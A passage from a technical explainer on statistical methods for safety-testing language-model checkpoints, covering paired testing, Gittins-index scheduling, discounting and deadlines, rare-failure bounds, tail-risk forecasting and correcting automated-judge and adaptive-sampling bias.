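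Latif and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of the correlation in a safety test. They ran Qwen3, another open model, on the same prompts with its reasoning mode on and off. In the version with 8 billion parameters, reasoning raised the rate of unsafe answers by 1.7 points. A paired test gave a probability of about 5% that so large a difference would occur by chance. An unpaired test would give 20% or more, even with all 1,640 prompts in the audit. The gap between these probabilities implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 between the two sets of results. Both sets came from two modes of one checkpoint, so the correlation between two neighbouring checkpoints could be different.

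A correlation of 0.6 between checkpoints' results on the same items would make round-robin testing much more accurate. With 40 shared items, the chance that a checkpoint with a true score of 0.90 passes more tests than one with 0.95 falls from 14% to about 3%. That is close to the 2% chance when each checkpoint is tested on its own set of 200 items. Ties remain about as common, at 13%.

An adaptive rule loses part of this advantage when it gives checkpoints different numbers of tests. Biased-robin, for example, might give a strong checkpoint 140 tests and a weak one 24. The table compares this split with equal shares of the same 164 tests, for checkpoints with scores near 0.90 and a correlation of 0.8 on shared items:

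| Tests | Items | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 82 each | Different | 4.7 points |
| 140 and 24 | Different | 6.6 points |
| 140 and 24 | 24 shared, comparison on those only | 3.9 points |
| 82 each | All shared | 2.1 points |

In the third row, the evaluator ignores 116 of the stronger checkpoint's results. Comparing the stronger checkpoint's average over all 140 items with the other's average over 24 would be less precise, with a standard error of 5.8 points, because the other checkpoint has no results for the extra items.

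The unequal split still makes sense if the weak checkpoint is so far behind that 24 tests are enough to rule it out. To keep as much of the pairing as possible, the evaluator can give every checkpoint the items in the same random order. Any two checkpoints then share all the items that the less-tested one has taken. Rules that drop checkpoints in rounds keep even more of the pairing, because the survivors have all taken the same number of tests and can share every item.

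Shared items don't help the evaluator measure the checkpoints' absolute safety. If the 40 items are unusually easy, all ten checkpoints look safer than they are. With a correlation of 0.8, the 400 results from ten checkpoints on 40 shared items measure the average safety score about as precisely as 49 independent tests would. A developer who wants to compare checkpoints should therefore use the same items for all of them, while one who wants to measure the general level of safety should use different items for each.

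### Successive rejects with shared questions

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (Lyu, Nejma and colleagues, 2026) combines paired testing with successive rejects, the rule that drops one candidate at a time. In Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), the models answer the same questions, and the evaluator compares them question by question. The evaluator has no settings to tune and does not need to estimate the correlation in advance.

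Lyu and colleagues prove that the guarantees of SySRs improve as the models become more similar. This helps with checkpoints, because neighbours with nearly equal scores are otherwise the hardest to separate. Across 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had a lower average error rate than every method they compared it with, and it needed the smallest worst-case budget to identify the best model reliably. The lay summary of *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* gives the possible saving as a factor of three.

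Xie and colleagues included SySRs among the methods they compared with GittinsEval. GittinsEval generally matched or beat SySRs at low budgets, even though it treats the candidates as independent. However, many of the candidates were easy to rule out, and the comparison used simple regret, which is small when a method picks the slightly worse of two near-equal candidates. Pairing should matter more for ten similar checkpoints, but neither paper tests that case.

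### Predicting the missing results

An evaluator can also use similarity to predict the results of tests nobody has run. Zhou and colleagues did this in the variant of UCB-E that helped on their hardest tables. Each table holds the test results, with a row for each model and a column for each question. The variant uses low-rank factorization, which fills the gaps in the table based on a few underlying patterns, such as a group of questions that the same models tend to fail.

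The predictions can be biased, and a biased prediction can make the wrong model look best. Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano (2026), in *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization*, correct for this with a method called PULSE. For each new test, the evaluator draws a random item that the model has not yet answered and adds up three quantities:

1. the results observed so far
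2. the predicted results for all the unanswered items
3. the new result minus its prediction, multiplied by the number of unanswered items

Dividing the total by the number of items estimates the model's score. Suppose a checkpoint has been tested on 40 of 400 items and passed 36. The evaluator predicts a 95% chance of a pass on each of the other 360, but the true pass rate on them is 90%. The predictions alone would give a score of (36 + 342)/400 = 0.945, which is too high. With the correction, the estimate is 0.99 if the checkpoint passes the next item and 0.09 if it fails. The average of these two estimates, weighted by their true probabilities, is 0.90, which is correct.

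A single estimate of this kind is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from every step at which the evaluator tested the model. It also multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, based on how accurate they have been. With the best weight, the variance is at most 1 − ρ² times that of an average without predictions, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and actual results. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance to 36%, and a correlation of 0.5 only to 75%. If the predictions are useless, the best weight is 0 and the evaluator relies on observed results alone.

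Tolochinsky and colleagues tested PULSE on six benchmarks with about 2,200 models. It needed up to 46% fewer model calls than UCB-E to find the best model 95% of the time. Its first predictions require earlier models' results on the same items, which a developer could take from previous releases. PULSE tests each model on its own random items, so the evaluator loses the benefit of comparing models on the same items, though good predictions recover part of it by adjusting for each item's difficulty.

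The correction matters particularly for safety because, if a new fault appears halfway through a run, predictions based on earlier checkpoints will overstate the safety of later ones. PULSE removes this bias on average, but it cannot find the fault any faster, because the earlier results contain no sign of it.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, also use earlier models' results, but to choose questions for a single new model so that the interval around its score narrows as quickly as possible. The interval remains valid whenever the evaluator decides to stop. This method would suit a developer who has already chosen a checkpoint and wants to estimate its score on a fixed set of questions by asking only some of them.

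### Modelling the whole run

The two-checkpoint update extends to a whole training run. The evaluator gives every pair of checkpoints a correlation that declines with the number of training steps between them, so each result updates the estimates for all the checkpoints. Statisticians call this kind of model a Gaussian process.

Suppose ten evenly spaced checkpoints have a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours, 0.64 between checkpoints two places apart, and so on. If all ten start out equally uncertain, a first test on the fifth checkpoint reduces the total variance by 48% more than a first test on the first one, because the fifth has close neighbours on both sides. An evaluator charting safety over the run could therefore begin with a few well-spaced checkpoints and fill in the gaps later. Ordinary round-robin would be less efficient at the start, because it tests the checkpoints in order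 and so its early tests fall on close neighbours.

The correlations are hard to choose because a single run with ten checkpoints provides little evidence about them, so the evaluator would have to rely on previous runs. The OLMo results suggest assuming a much weaker correlation across the boundary between two training stages, and the harmful fine-tuning results suggest always leaving some probability for a sudden break.

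Modelling correlations also makes the Gittins index harder to use. The uncertainty about each checkpoint then depends on how often the evaluator has tested its neighbours as well as the checkpoint itself, so the single precomputed table that makes GittinsEval fast no longer covers every case.

Xie and colleagues tried a version of GittinsEval with correlated candidates. It helped on some groups of MMLU subjects but slowed progress on PIQA, possibly because a poorly chosen correlation pulls together the estimates of candidates that differ. They list better use of correlations as future work. Until someone tests a model with correlated candidates on checkpoints, giving every checkpoint the same items in the same random order is a safer way to benefit from their similarity, because the evaluator doesn't have to guess how similar they are.

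## Setting the discount rate and the horizon

The index theorem also assumes a known, constant discount factor. The factors of 0.9 and 0.99 in the earlier examples come from published tables, not from safety testing, but the choice between them can change which checkpoint gets the next test. Suppose the evaluator is looking for failures to repair, so each failed test earns a reward of 1. One checkpoint is known to fail 80% of its tests, and another has never been tested. At a factor of 0.9, the untested checkpoint's index is 0.703, so the evaluator keeps testing the known one indefinitely. At 0.99, the index is 0.870 and the untested checkpoint gets the next test.

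### Where a discount factor could come from

The discount factor β can represent the risk that testing ends early. If β is the probability that testing continues after each test, the expected number of tests is 1/(1−β). Suppose a team runs 100 tests a day and estimates a 5% chance each day that a manager will stop the work. The factor per test is then 0.95^(1/100), or about 0.9995, and the team can expect to run about 1,950 tests. It has an 81% chance of completing a 400-test budget. A factor of 0.99 would imply a 63% chance that testing stops within the first day, which few teams would plan for.

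Another source is the cost of delay. If each week of delay costs 1% of a release's value, the factor per test is 0.99^(1/*N*), where *N* is the number of tests the developer can run in a week:

| Kind of test | Tests per week | Factor per test | Horizon, 1/(1−β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 10,000 | 0.999999 | 995,000 tests |
| 40-minute tasks, one at a time | 252 | 0.99996 | 25,000 tests |
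| Week-long expert exercises | 1 | 0.99 | 100 tests |

The last of 400 tests counts 99.96% as much as the first with short prompts, and 98.4% as much with 40-minute tasks. The budget runs out long before discounting has any real effect, and would even if a week's delay reduced a test's value by 10% instead of 1%.

Using the factor of 0.999999 in the classical index would therefore be a mistake. At that factor, an untested checkpoint has an index between 0.998 and 0.999. The lower bound comes from leaving the checkpoint if it passes any of its first 1,000 tests, and the upper bound from assuming that a single test would reveal its true failure rate. An evaluator using this index would abandon a checkpoint that fails 96% of its tests for an untested one, and would keep testing the new one even after it passed its first test.

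Trying the untested checkpoint makes sense with a million tests left, but not with 400. The known checkpoint would yield an average of 384 failures in 400 tests, or 0.96 per test. Even if one test revealed the untested checkpoint's exact failure rate, its index over 400 tests would be only 0.952, so the evaluator should stay with the known one.

### Discounting the release instead of the tests

For a developer choosing a release candidate, delaying a test loses value only if it also delays the release. Chick and Gans (2009), in *Economic Analysis of Simulation Selection Problems*, study a problem of this kind. A manager uses computer simulations to choose among proposed systems, such as supply chains, and earns nothing until one of them goes ahead. Each run costs *c* and takes time η. At a discount rate of δ, that delay multiplies the value of the chosen system by *e*^(−δη). The manager maximises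 the discounted value of that system minus the discounted cost of the runs.

In the main example, a manager is evaluating one proposed system. The discount rate is 10% a year and each simulation run takes 20 minutes, so the horizon is about 263,000 runs. The results have a standard deviation of $10 million. If the runs are free, the manager should approve the system after 14 runs if the average result is at least $10 million, or after 663 runs (9.2 days) if it is at least $1 million. If the results stay poor, the manager should keep simulating forever, because doing so delays nothing valuable.

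If each run costs $1, however, a manager who can also reject the system should run at most 5,120 simulations, which take 71 days. That is about 2% of the discounting horizon, even though $1 is tiny compared with the sums at stake. For a developer whose tests cost money, the price per test is likewise a more useful setting than the discount factor. The price also has to be chosen carefully, as the experiments with GittinsEval showed.

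Chick and Gans could not establish that an optimal index exists when there are several systems, and *Update on economic approach to simulation selection problems* retracts their earlier claim that one does. The manager can either simulate a system or choose it, much as in a Pandora's box problem where she may take a box without opening it. The known conditions for an index in such problems do not appear to hold, and their online supplement gives a numerical counterexample. Chick and Gans turned instead to rules based on the expected value of further information, which came close to the optimum in their numerical examples.

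Their model excludes release dates fixed in advance, and they question whether such dates are wise. A fixed date prevents the manager from releasing early when the results are clear or testing longer when they are not.

### Why a deadline breaks the theorem

But many developers have a fixed date or a fixed number of tests. Yao (2006), in *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process*, describes geometric discounting, the constant factor used so far, and the finite horizon as the two most important ways to weight rewards over time. With a finite horizon, every reward counts fully up to the last test, and later rewards don't count. The theorem covers only geometric discounting. Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, credits Berry and Fristedt's 1985 book on bandit problems with showing that the theorem fails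 in general for other weightings.

The index itself is easy to adapt to a finite horizon. With *m* tests left, the evaluator sets β to 1 and considers only stopping rules that end within *m* tests. The finite-horizon index is the highest ratio of expected failures to expected tests that any of these rules achieves.

A small example shows why choosing the highest index can still be wrong. Two tests remain. One checkpoint is untested, and the other has failed five of its nine tests. Starting from a uniform prior, the values are:

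| | Untested | Five failures in nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Index with two tests left | 0.556 | 0.559 |
| Index with one test left | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| Expected failures if this checkpoint goes first | 1.106 | 1.091 |

The checkpoint with nine results has the higher index, but the evaluator would find more failures on average by starting with the untested one. Whichever checkpoint is left until later can get only one test, and the evaluator cannot use the result. This delay lowers the untested checkpoint's index by 0.056, compared with only 0.014 for the other, because much of the untested checkpoint's value comes from what the evaluator can learn by testing it.

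Under geometric discounting, a pause would shrink all of a waiting checkpoint's future rewards by the same factor and leave its index unchanged. With a deadline, a pause would cut off the last of those rewards. The remaining time becomes part of every checkpoint's state, so the state changes even while a checkpoint waits, but the theorem requires it to stay fixed.

The finite-horizon index is still exactly optimal when there are two checkpoints and the evaluator already knows the failure rate of one. A developer comparing a new checkpoint with a thoroughly tested predecessor is close to this situation.

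### What the finite-horizon index recovers

When more than one checkpoint is unknown, the finite-horizon index is a heuristic, but it collects rewards well. Lattimore proved that, for normally distributed results and a flat prior, its cumulative regret grows only logarithmically with the number of tests when the gaps between the arms' mean rewards are fixed. In simulations with 2, 5 and 10 arms and up to 10,000 pulls, it clearly beat Thompson sampling and a standard upper-confidence-bound rule. With two arms and 2,000 pulls, it behaved almost exactly like the best possible rule.

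The index explores less as the deadline approaches. Lattimore proved that, with *m* tests left, it exceeds the expected reward by at most

√(2 ln(*m*/(ln *m*)^1.5))

standard deviations of the evaluator's beliefs. That is 2.6 standard deviations with 400 tests left, 1.9 with 40 and 1.5 with 10. Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, describes cheaper approximations in which the extra credit for uncertainty depends on the remaining tests divided by the number the arm has already had. Ordinary upper-confidence-bound rules use the number of tests run so far, so the credit they give an untested arm keeps growing until the end.

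Exploring less near the deadline suits an evaluator who is repairing failures, but the coins problem showed that it does not suit one who is choosing a release candidate.

The deadline also adds computation, because every waiting checkpoint's index changes after each test. For ten checkpoints and 400 pass-or-fail tests, recalculating every index by bisection takes about 1.4 billion small sums, which an ordinary computer can finish in minutes.

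The prior needs more care. Lattimore's logarithmic guarantee for a fixed number of tests relies on a flat prior. With other priors, the rule eventually recovers from a bad choice, but the damage can be large in the meantime. A poor prior is more serious in a bandit problem than in a prediction problem, where new data soon correct it, because an evaluator who starts with too much confidence in one checkpoint may not collect the results that would correct it.

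### When nobody knows when testing will end

Some testing programmes have no set end. A constant discount factor is risky here because, as an earlier example showed, the evaluator can abandon the better checkpoint for good. Gutin and Farias (2016), in *Optimistic Gittins Indices*, proved that for any fixed factor there is a two-arm problem in which cumulative regret grows in proportion to the number of tests. They propose raising the factor as testing continues, to 1 − 1/*t* at test *t*. Madani and colleagues, who had a known deadline, lowered it. On a 400-test budget, the two schedules run in opposite directions:

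| Test number | Factor with an unknown end | Factor with a known end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.997 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 391 | 0.997 | 0.900 |

Recalculating exact indices with a changing factor is slow, so Gutin and Farias use an approximation. They assume that the evaluator will learn an arm's true rate after *K* tests. This makes testing look more valuable than it is, so the result is never below the exact index. With *K* = 1, the optimistic index λ solves

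λ = *m* + β × E[max(λ − *R*, 0)]

where *R* is the unknown failure rate and *m* its mean. For an untested checkpoint with a uniform prior, the solution is (1 − √(1−β))/β. That gives 0.760 at a factor of 0.9 and 0.909 at 0.99, compared with exact indices of 0.703 and 0.870.

Gutin and Farias proved that, with a uniform prior and pass-or-fail results, this rule's cumulative regret grows as slowly as possible in the long run. They also simulated ten arms with uniformly distributed success rates over 1,000 pulls, using a discount factor of 1 − 1/(100 + *t*). The table below restates their results in terms of failures found in checkpoints. The round-robin row comes from a direct calculation for the same problem.

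| Rule | Average shortfall in failures found |
|---|---|
| Exact Gittins index | 17.5 |
| Optimistic index, *K* = 3 | 18.0 |
| Optimistic index, *K* = 1 | 18.1 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 27.4 |
| Round-robin | 409 |

In the simulation, an evaluator who knew the worst checkpoint from the start would find 909 failures on average. The exact Gittins index finds about 892, Thompson sampling about 882, and round-robin 500. For this job, adapting to results matters far more than the choice of adaptive rule or discount schedule. The simulation exaggerates the likely gain on a safety test, because its failure rates range from 0 to 1, while those of most release candidates would probably be much closer together.

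### New checkpoints and new attacks

A saved checkpoint's weights stay "frozen", in Weber's term, while it waits to be tested. A developer who repairs a fault normally saves a new checkpoint instead of changing the old one, which adds to the set of checkpoints to test. Peter Whittle extended the Gittins index to allow for new arrivals in 1981, and Scully and Terenin explain that it stays optimal in several problems where new options arrive at random, at a constant rate and from a fixed distribution.

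Training runs usually save checkpoints on a schedule, and with scheduled arrivals the index is only a heuristic. Suppose the evaluator knows that a checkpoint certain to fail every test will arrive in two tests' time. All later tests should go to that checkpoint, so only two tests remain for the existing ones. With a discount factor of 0.99, the classical index still ranks an untested checkpoint above one that fails 80% of its tests. Following the index yields 1.2 failures on average before the new checkpoint arrives, while staying with the known checkpoint yields 1.6. The index is still convenient, because the evaluator can add each new checkpoint without recalculating the other indices.

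A failed test may also lead to a repair, which creates a new checkpoint. Scully and Terenin describe "branching bandits", in which working on one option can produce others, and an index rule is still optimal in several versions of the problem. The original checkpoint's index must then include the value of its possible successors. If the original stays in the pool, however, its test results are also evidence about the repaired version, so the checkpoints are no longer independent.

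Changes to the tests cause more trouble than changes to the pool. When red teamers discover a new attack, a checkpoint's failure rate can rise while it isn't being tested, even though its weights stay the same. In a 1988 paper, Whittle called arms that change while idle "restless". Niño-Mora (2010) explains in *Multi-armed restless bandits, index policies, and dynamic priority allocation* that finding the optimal rule for them is generally intractable.

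Whittle also proposed an index for restless arms. It adds a charge to each test of a checkpoint and none to leaving the checkpoint alone. The index is the charge at which testing and waiting are equally good, and it equals the Gittins index when the checkpoint is frozen. A restless checkpoint has an index only if raising the charge never makes testing the better choice where waiting was better before, and the evaluator has to verify this for each model. According to Niño-Mora, the resulting rules are often nearly optimal in experiments, but proving a bound on how far they fall short of the optimum remained an open problem.

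Whittle's index could suit tests that become outdated gradually and separately for each checkpoint. It fits a new attack less well, because the attack affects every checkpoint at once and the index relies on checkpoints changing independently. The evaluator should then use a simpler procedure, such as keeping the test suite fixed within each round and, when a new attack appears, starting the next round by giving every checkpoint the same number of new items.

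Old results can still inform the prior. Suppose a checkpoint failed 2 of 40 tests before the new attack, and the evaluator counts each old result as a tenth of a new one. The distribution over its failure rate then changes from Beta(3, 39) to Beta(1.2, 4.8). The mean rises from 0.07 to 0.20 because the uniform prior now counts for more, and the much wider distribution makes the checkpoint worth testing again.

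### Loading costs and parallel tests

The theorem assumes that switching checkpoints takes no time, but loading a large model onto a machine does take time. If every test is a pass, the index rule switches after each test, as in the earlier example of ten untested checkpoints. At ten minutes per load, 400 tests on a single machine would require about 67 hours of loading. A round-robin evaluator can run each checkpoint's 40 tests in one block and spend only 100 minutes on loading.

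Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1994 that, with switching costs, no index calculated from each arm alone is optimal in general. A tester who leaves a checkpoint incurs the switching cost again on returning, and the chance of wanting to return depends on how the other checkpoints perform.

An evaluator can still subtract the loading cost from the expected reward before calculating the ratio. Suppose loading costs half as much as a failure is worth, and the discount factor is 0.9. For a checkpoint that fails 70% of its tests, the index drops from 0.70 to 0.65, because the evaluator can spread the cost over many tests. For an untested checkpoint, it drops from 0.703 to somewhere between 0.56 and 0.63, because the evaluator may leave after a test or two, so the loading cost reverses their order. This adjusted index is only a heuristic, and it works best if the evaluator also tests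 in blocks. A developer with enough machines can avoid the problem by keeping every checkpoint loaded.

Testing the checkpoints with the highest indices at the same time, the natural extension to several machines, can also fall short of the optimum. Suppose there are two machines, only one can work on a given checkpoint at a time, and the discount factor is 0.9 per batch of tests. For checkpoints A and B, the first batch finds 6 failures and later batches find none. For checkpoint C, the first batch finds 1 failure, the second finds 10 and later batches find none. The indices are 6 for A and B, and 5.26 for C.

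Starting with A and B gives a discounted total of 21.0. Starting with A and C gives 21.4, because C's two batches have to run one after the other and the second machine can work on B in the meantime. Long investigations should therefore sometimes start early, even when their index is not among the highest. Following the index loses little here, and Scully and Terenin cite several results showing that it is close to optimal in queues with more than one server. The index is a reasonable heuristic if the evaluator sees results often enough to act on them.

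If all 400 tests run at once, the evaluator has no early results to act on and, with equal priors, may as well give every checkpoint 40 tests. Avoiding delay is rarely enough reason to run them all at once. If each test takes 40 minutes, running everything at once takes 40 minutes, while ten rounds of 40 tests take 6 hours 40 minutes. If a week's delay reduces a release's value by 1%, the nine extra rounds reduce it by less than 0.04%, and the evaluator can redirect the remaining tests after each round.

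## Rare failures and what the results can support

An adaptive rule learns from failures, and most of the examples so far had failure rates of 5% or more. The failures that worry developers most may occur in one test in a thousand or fewer. The rule then has almost nothing to learn from, and the evaluator may finish testing without seeing a failure, which is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

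### When no failure appears

A checkpoint that fails 0.1% of the time has a 0.999^200, or 0.82, probability of showing no failures in 200 tests. For a checkpoint that fails 0.5% of the time, the probability is 0.37. The second checkpoint fails five times as often, but in 200 tests each, it records more failures than the first only about 56% of the time. They tie about 36% of the time, and otherwise the safer one records more failures.

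With ten checkpoints and 400 tests, the signal is even weaker. Suppose nine checkpoints fail 0.1% of the time and the tenth fails 0.5% of the time. Round-robin testing then has a 57% chance of finding no failures. The Gittins rule, with failures as the reward, behaves like round-robin until the first failure, so more often than not it would test all the checkpoints equally throughout. When failures do occur, the first comes from one of the nine safer checkpoints about 64% of the time, and the rule then runs its follow-up tests on that checkpoint instead of the riskiest one.

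Rules that drop checkpoints also work poorly when failures are rare. Sequential halving would drop five of the ten checkpoints after ten tests each. Even the worst checkpoint has a 95% chance of passing all ten tests, so the first round eliminates checkpoints almost at random.

### The rule of three

Finding no failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no failures in *n* independent tests is (1−*p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this probability equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/*n*, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

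| Tests without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A checkpoint that passes all 40 tests in its round-robin share could therefore still have a failure rate of 7%. Lowering the upper limit on one checkpoint's failure rate to 0.1% would cost about $25 with the short refusal prompts priced earlier, but about $17,900 with agentic tasks at $5.98 each.

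Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and recommends considering how thoroughly the researchers looked as well as how many patients they studied. The arithmetic accounts only for the number of patients. Similarly, if an evaluator's grader misses half the failures, the calculated limit applies only to failures the grader detects.

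Requiring zero failures also rejects many good checkpoints. A checkpoint with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit of 1%, passes all 299 tests only 22% of the time. If the developer allows one failure, 473 tests are needed, and the same checkpoint still passes only about 32% of the time. The checkpoint's failure rate must be far below the limit, or the number of tests much larger, before the developer can expect to confirm that it meets the limit.

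Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. After *n* clean tests, the odds in favour of the lower rate *p*₀ over the higher rate *p*₁ grow by a factor of

[(1−*p*₀)/(1−*p*₁)]^*n*

If a checkpoint's failure rate is either 0.5% or 1%, 138 tests without a failure double the odds that it is the lower rate, and 458 multiply those odds by ten. The 40 tests each checkpoint gets under round-robin testing multiply them by only 1.2, even if all 40 are clean. If the two possible rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, even 520 clean tests multiply the odds by just 1.3. Kaur calculates that 100,000 clean tests cannot double the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the lower rate is half that.

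Better tests can help far more than a better schedule. Kaur gives the example of a red-teaming campaign that would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against a safe one. If one such campaign fails, it provides as much evidence that the model is safe as about 4,400 clean prompts provide that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. The evidence comes from the difference between the two success rates, so an attack that works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models provides none.

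### Getting more from each test

A pass-or-fail score discards information that could distinguish two checkpoints that have passed every test. Suppose the grader also marks near misses, such as an answer that begins to help and then stops. If near misses are ten times as common as failures, the two checkpoints at the start of this section have near-miss rates of 1% and 5%. With 200 tests each, the more dangerous checkpoint records more near misses than the other about 99% of the time, whereas it records more failures 56% of the time. An adaptive rule could use near misses as its reward. This approach assumes that near misses and failures rise and fall together, but a change in training could break that link.

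Repeating a prompt is another way to find failures that a single answer misses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) compared 5 answers with 150 answers to each of 5,694 prompts. For one small model, 4,923 prompts produced no failure in the 5-answer run, but 790 of those did in the 150-answer run. For the other model, 214 of 5,610 such prompts produced a failure in the 150-answer run.

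More samples can also change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, up to 10,000 times each. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 samples per request. By 10,000 samples, Llama had answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once, compared with 63.9% for Qwen. A developer who expects attackers to repeat their requests could therefore prefer a different checkpoint than a developer who expects each user to ask once.

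Ten thousand samples per request is a lot to run on every checkpoint. Angell and colleagues reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one 20% of the time. In 500 samples, the original would produce 0.05 harmful answers on average. The unsafe version would produce about 100, each with an average weight of 0.0005, and 100 × 0.0005/500 gives the correct estimate of 1 in 10,000. On their benchmarks, the method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, which a developer testing its own checkpoints has.

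These methods measure the risk of prompts that the evaluator already has. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst prompts in a much larger set that nobody has tested. The steps are:

1. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance *p* that one answer to it shows the harmful behaviour.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*).
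3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has 1%. The negative logarithms are 6.9 and 4.6, a drop of one third. The line assumes they drop by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, which gives 4.6% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. Two checkpoints that have never failed a test could have very different forecasts.

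Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test and deployment sizes, 72% of forecasts were that close and 34% were too low. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates, and a forecast based on ten queries can change considerably with a different sample. Jones and colleagues also assumed that later queries would come from the same distribution as the test queries. Attackers who adapt to the model would violate this assumption.

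In one experiment on dividing a budget, a red team had to use the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks, after seeing 100 to 1,000 queries from each. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. An evaluator could use forecasts of this kind to choose which checkpoint to examine next when there are no failures to count, though they would probably not distinguish between checkpoints with similar failure rates.

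### Checking the automated judge

When failures are rare, grading errors can outnumber them. If a judge model wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, a checkpoint with a true failure rate of 0.1% appears to fail about 1.1% of the time. The judge's error rate may also differ between checkpoints, for example if it misclassifies a new style of refusal as compliance.

Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, prove that collecting more judge scores is not always enough to identify the best candidate. Two situations can produce identical scores but have different best candidates, so a rule that uses no human review will pick the wrong candidate at least half the time in one of them.

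Human audits can correct the judge's errors, but evaluators tend to audit suspicious answers, which do not represent the rest. Suppose a judge flags 10 of a checkpoint's 400 answers. Experts review all 10, plus 39 chosen at random from the other 390. They find 6 real failures among the flagged answers and 1 among the 39 unflagged answers.

| Method | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (10 of 400) | 2.5% |
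| Average of audited answers (7 of 49) | 14.3% |
| Audits weighted by their probability (16 of 400) | 4.0% |

The last row counts the missed failure ten times because it had only a one-in-ten chance of being audited. Ao and colleagues use this weighting, starting from the judge's score and correcting it with each audit. The evaluator has to give every answer some chance of being audited and record that probability. The estimate is unbiased but noisy. It would have been 1.5% if the random audits had found no missed failures, and 6.5% if they had found two.

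In an earlier version of the paper, Ao and colleagues used the method to choose a model for sorting customer support tickets. It picked the best one in all 40 trials and cut audit costs by 90%. The current version includes a test on 385 bank customers' queries, with four combinations of model and prompt. All four gave the same answer to 338 of the queries, so the correct labels for those could not affect the ranking. Finding a combination within one percentage point of the best took 222 labels on average, but only 28 when the method checked just the other 47 queries. Neighbouring checkpoints would often agree too, so checking only the questions they disagree on could save a lot of expert time on multiple-choice safety tests. This works less well for free text, where two refusals may differ in what they reveal.

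### Why the winner looks too safe

Suppose ten checkpoints all fail 5% of the time, and a developer runs 100 separate tests on each. The checkpoint with the fewest failures will show a failure rate of about 2% on average, but it is no safer than the others. The developer has picked the luckiest of ten results and would see about 5% on a second run.

The same luck makes the usual confidence limits unreliable. For one failure in 100 tests, the 95% upper limit is 4.7%. A single checkpoint with a true failure rate of 5% has one failure or none less than 4% of the time. If all ten checkpoints have that rate, the best-looking one has one failure or none about 31% of the time. A developer who reports its limit without mentioning the other nine is therefore wrong far more often than the stated 5%.

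One correction is to divide the permitted error equally among the ten checkpoints, with 0.5% for each. Each checkpoint then has to pass 528 tests without a failure, rather than 299, to support an upper limit of 1% on its failure rate. Bayesian estimates would need no such correction if the prior accurately described how much the checkpoints vary. A uniform prior overstates this variation, so after two failures in 100 tests it gives an estimated failure rate of 2.9%, still well below 5%.

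### Averages from an adaptive schedule

As in the two-treatment trials, an adaptive rule adds a second bias, which is present even if the developer never picks a winner. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias and How to Correct for It*, prove that each option's average observed reward is, in expectation, at or below its true value if the rule meets two conditions. First, given the same number of tests, a better record must never make the rule less likely to choose an option. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. They show that several standard bandit rules meet both conditions. The Gittins rule should too, since a checkpoint's index rises with its rewards and does not depend on the other checkpoints.

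In safety tests, the bias lowers the estimated rate of whichever outcome counts as the reward. Estimated pass rates are too low when passes are the reward. A search for failures instead underestimates failure rates, which makes the checkpoints look safer than they are.

Nie and colleagues work out a case with three tests that shows how large the effect can be. The evaluator tests two checkpoints once each and gives the third test to the one with the higher average reward, or to the first if they tie. With failures as the reward, the second checkpoint's average failure rate is too low by

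½ × *p*₂(1−*p*₂)(1−*p*₁)

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true failure rates. If these are 5% and 10%, the second checkpoint shows an average rate of only 5.7%. When it passes its first test, it never gets another, and its record stays at 0%. When it fails and the first checkpoint passes, it gets a second test, which it usually passes, and its record falls from 100% to 50%. With more tests the bias is usually much smaller, but it can persist for checkpoints that the rule has stopped testing.

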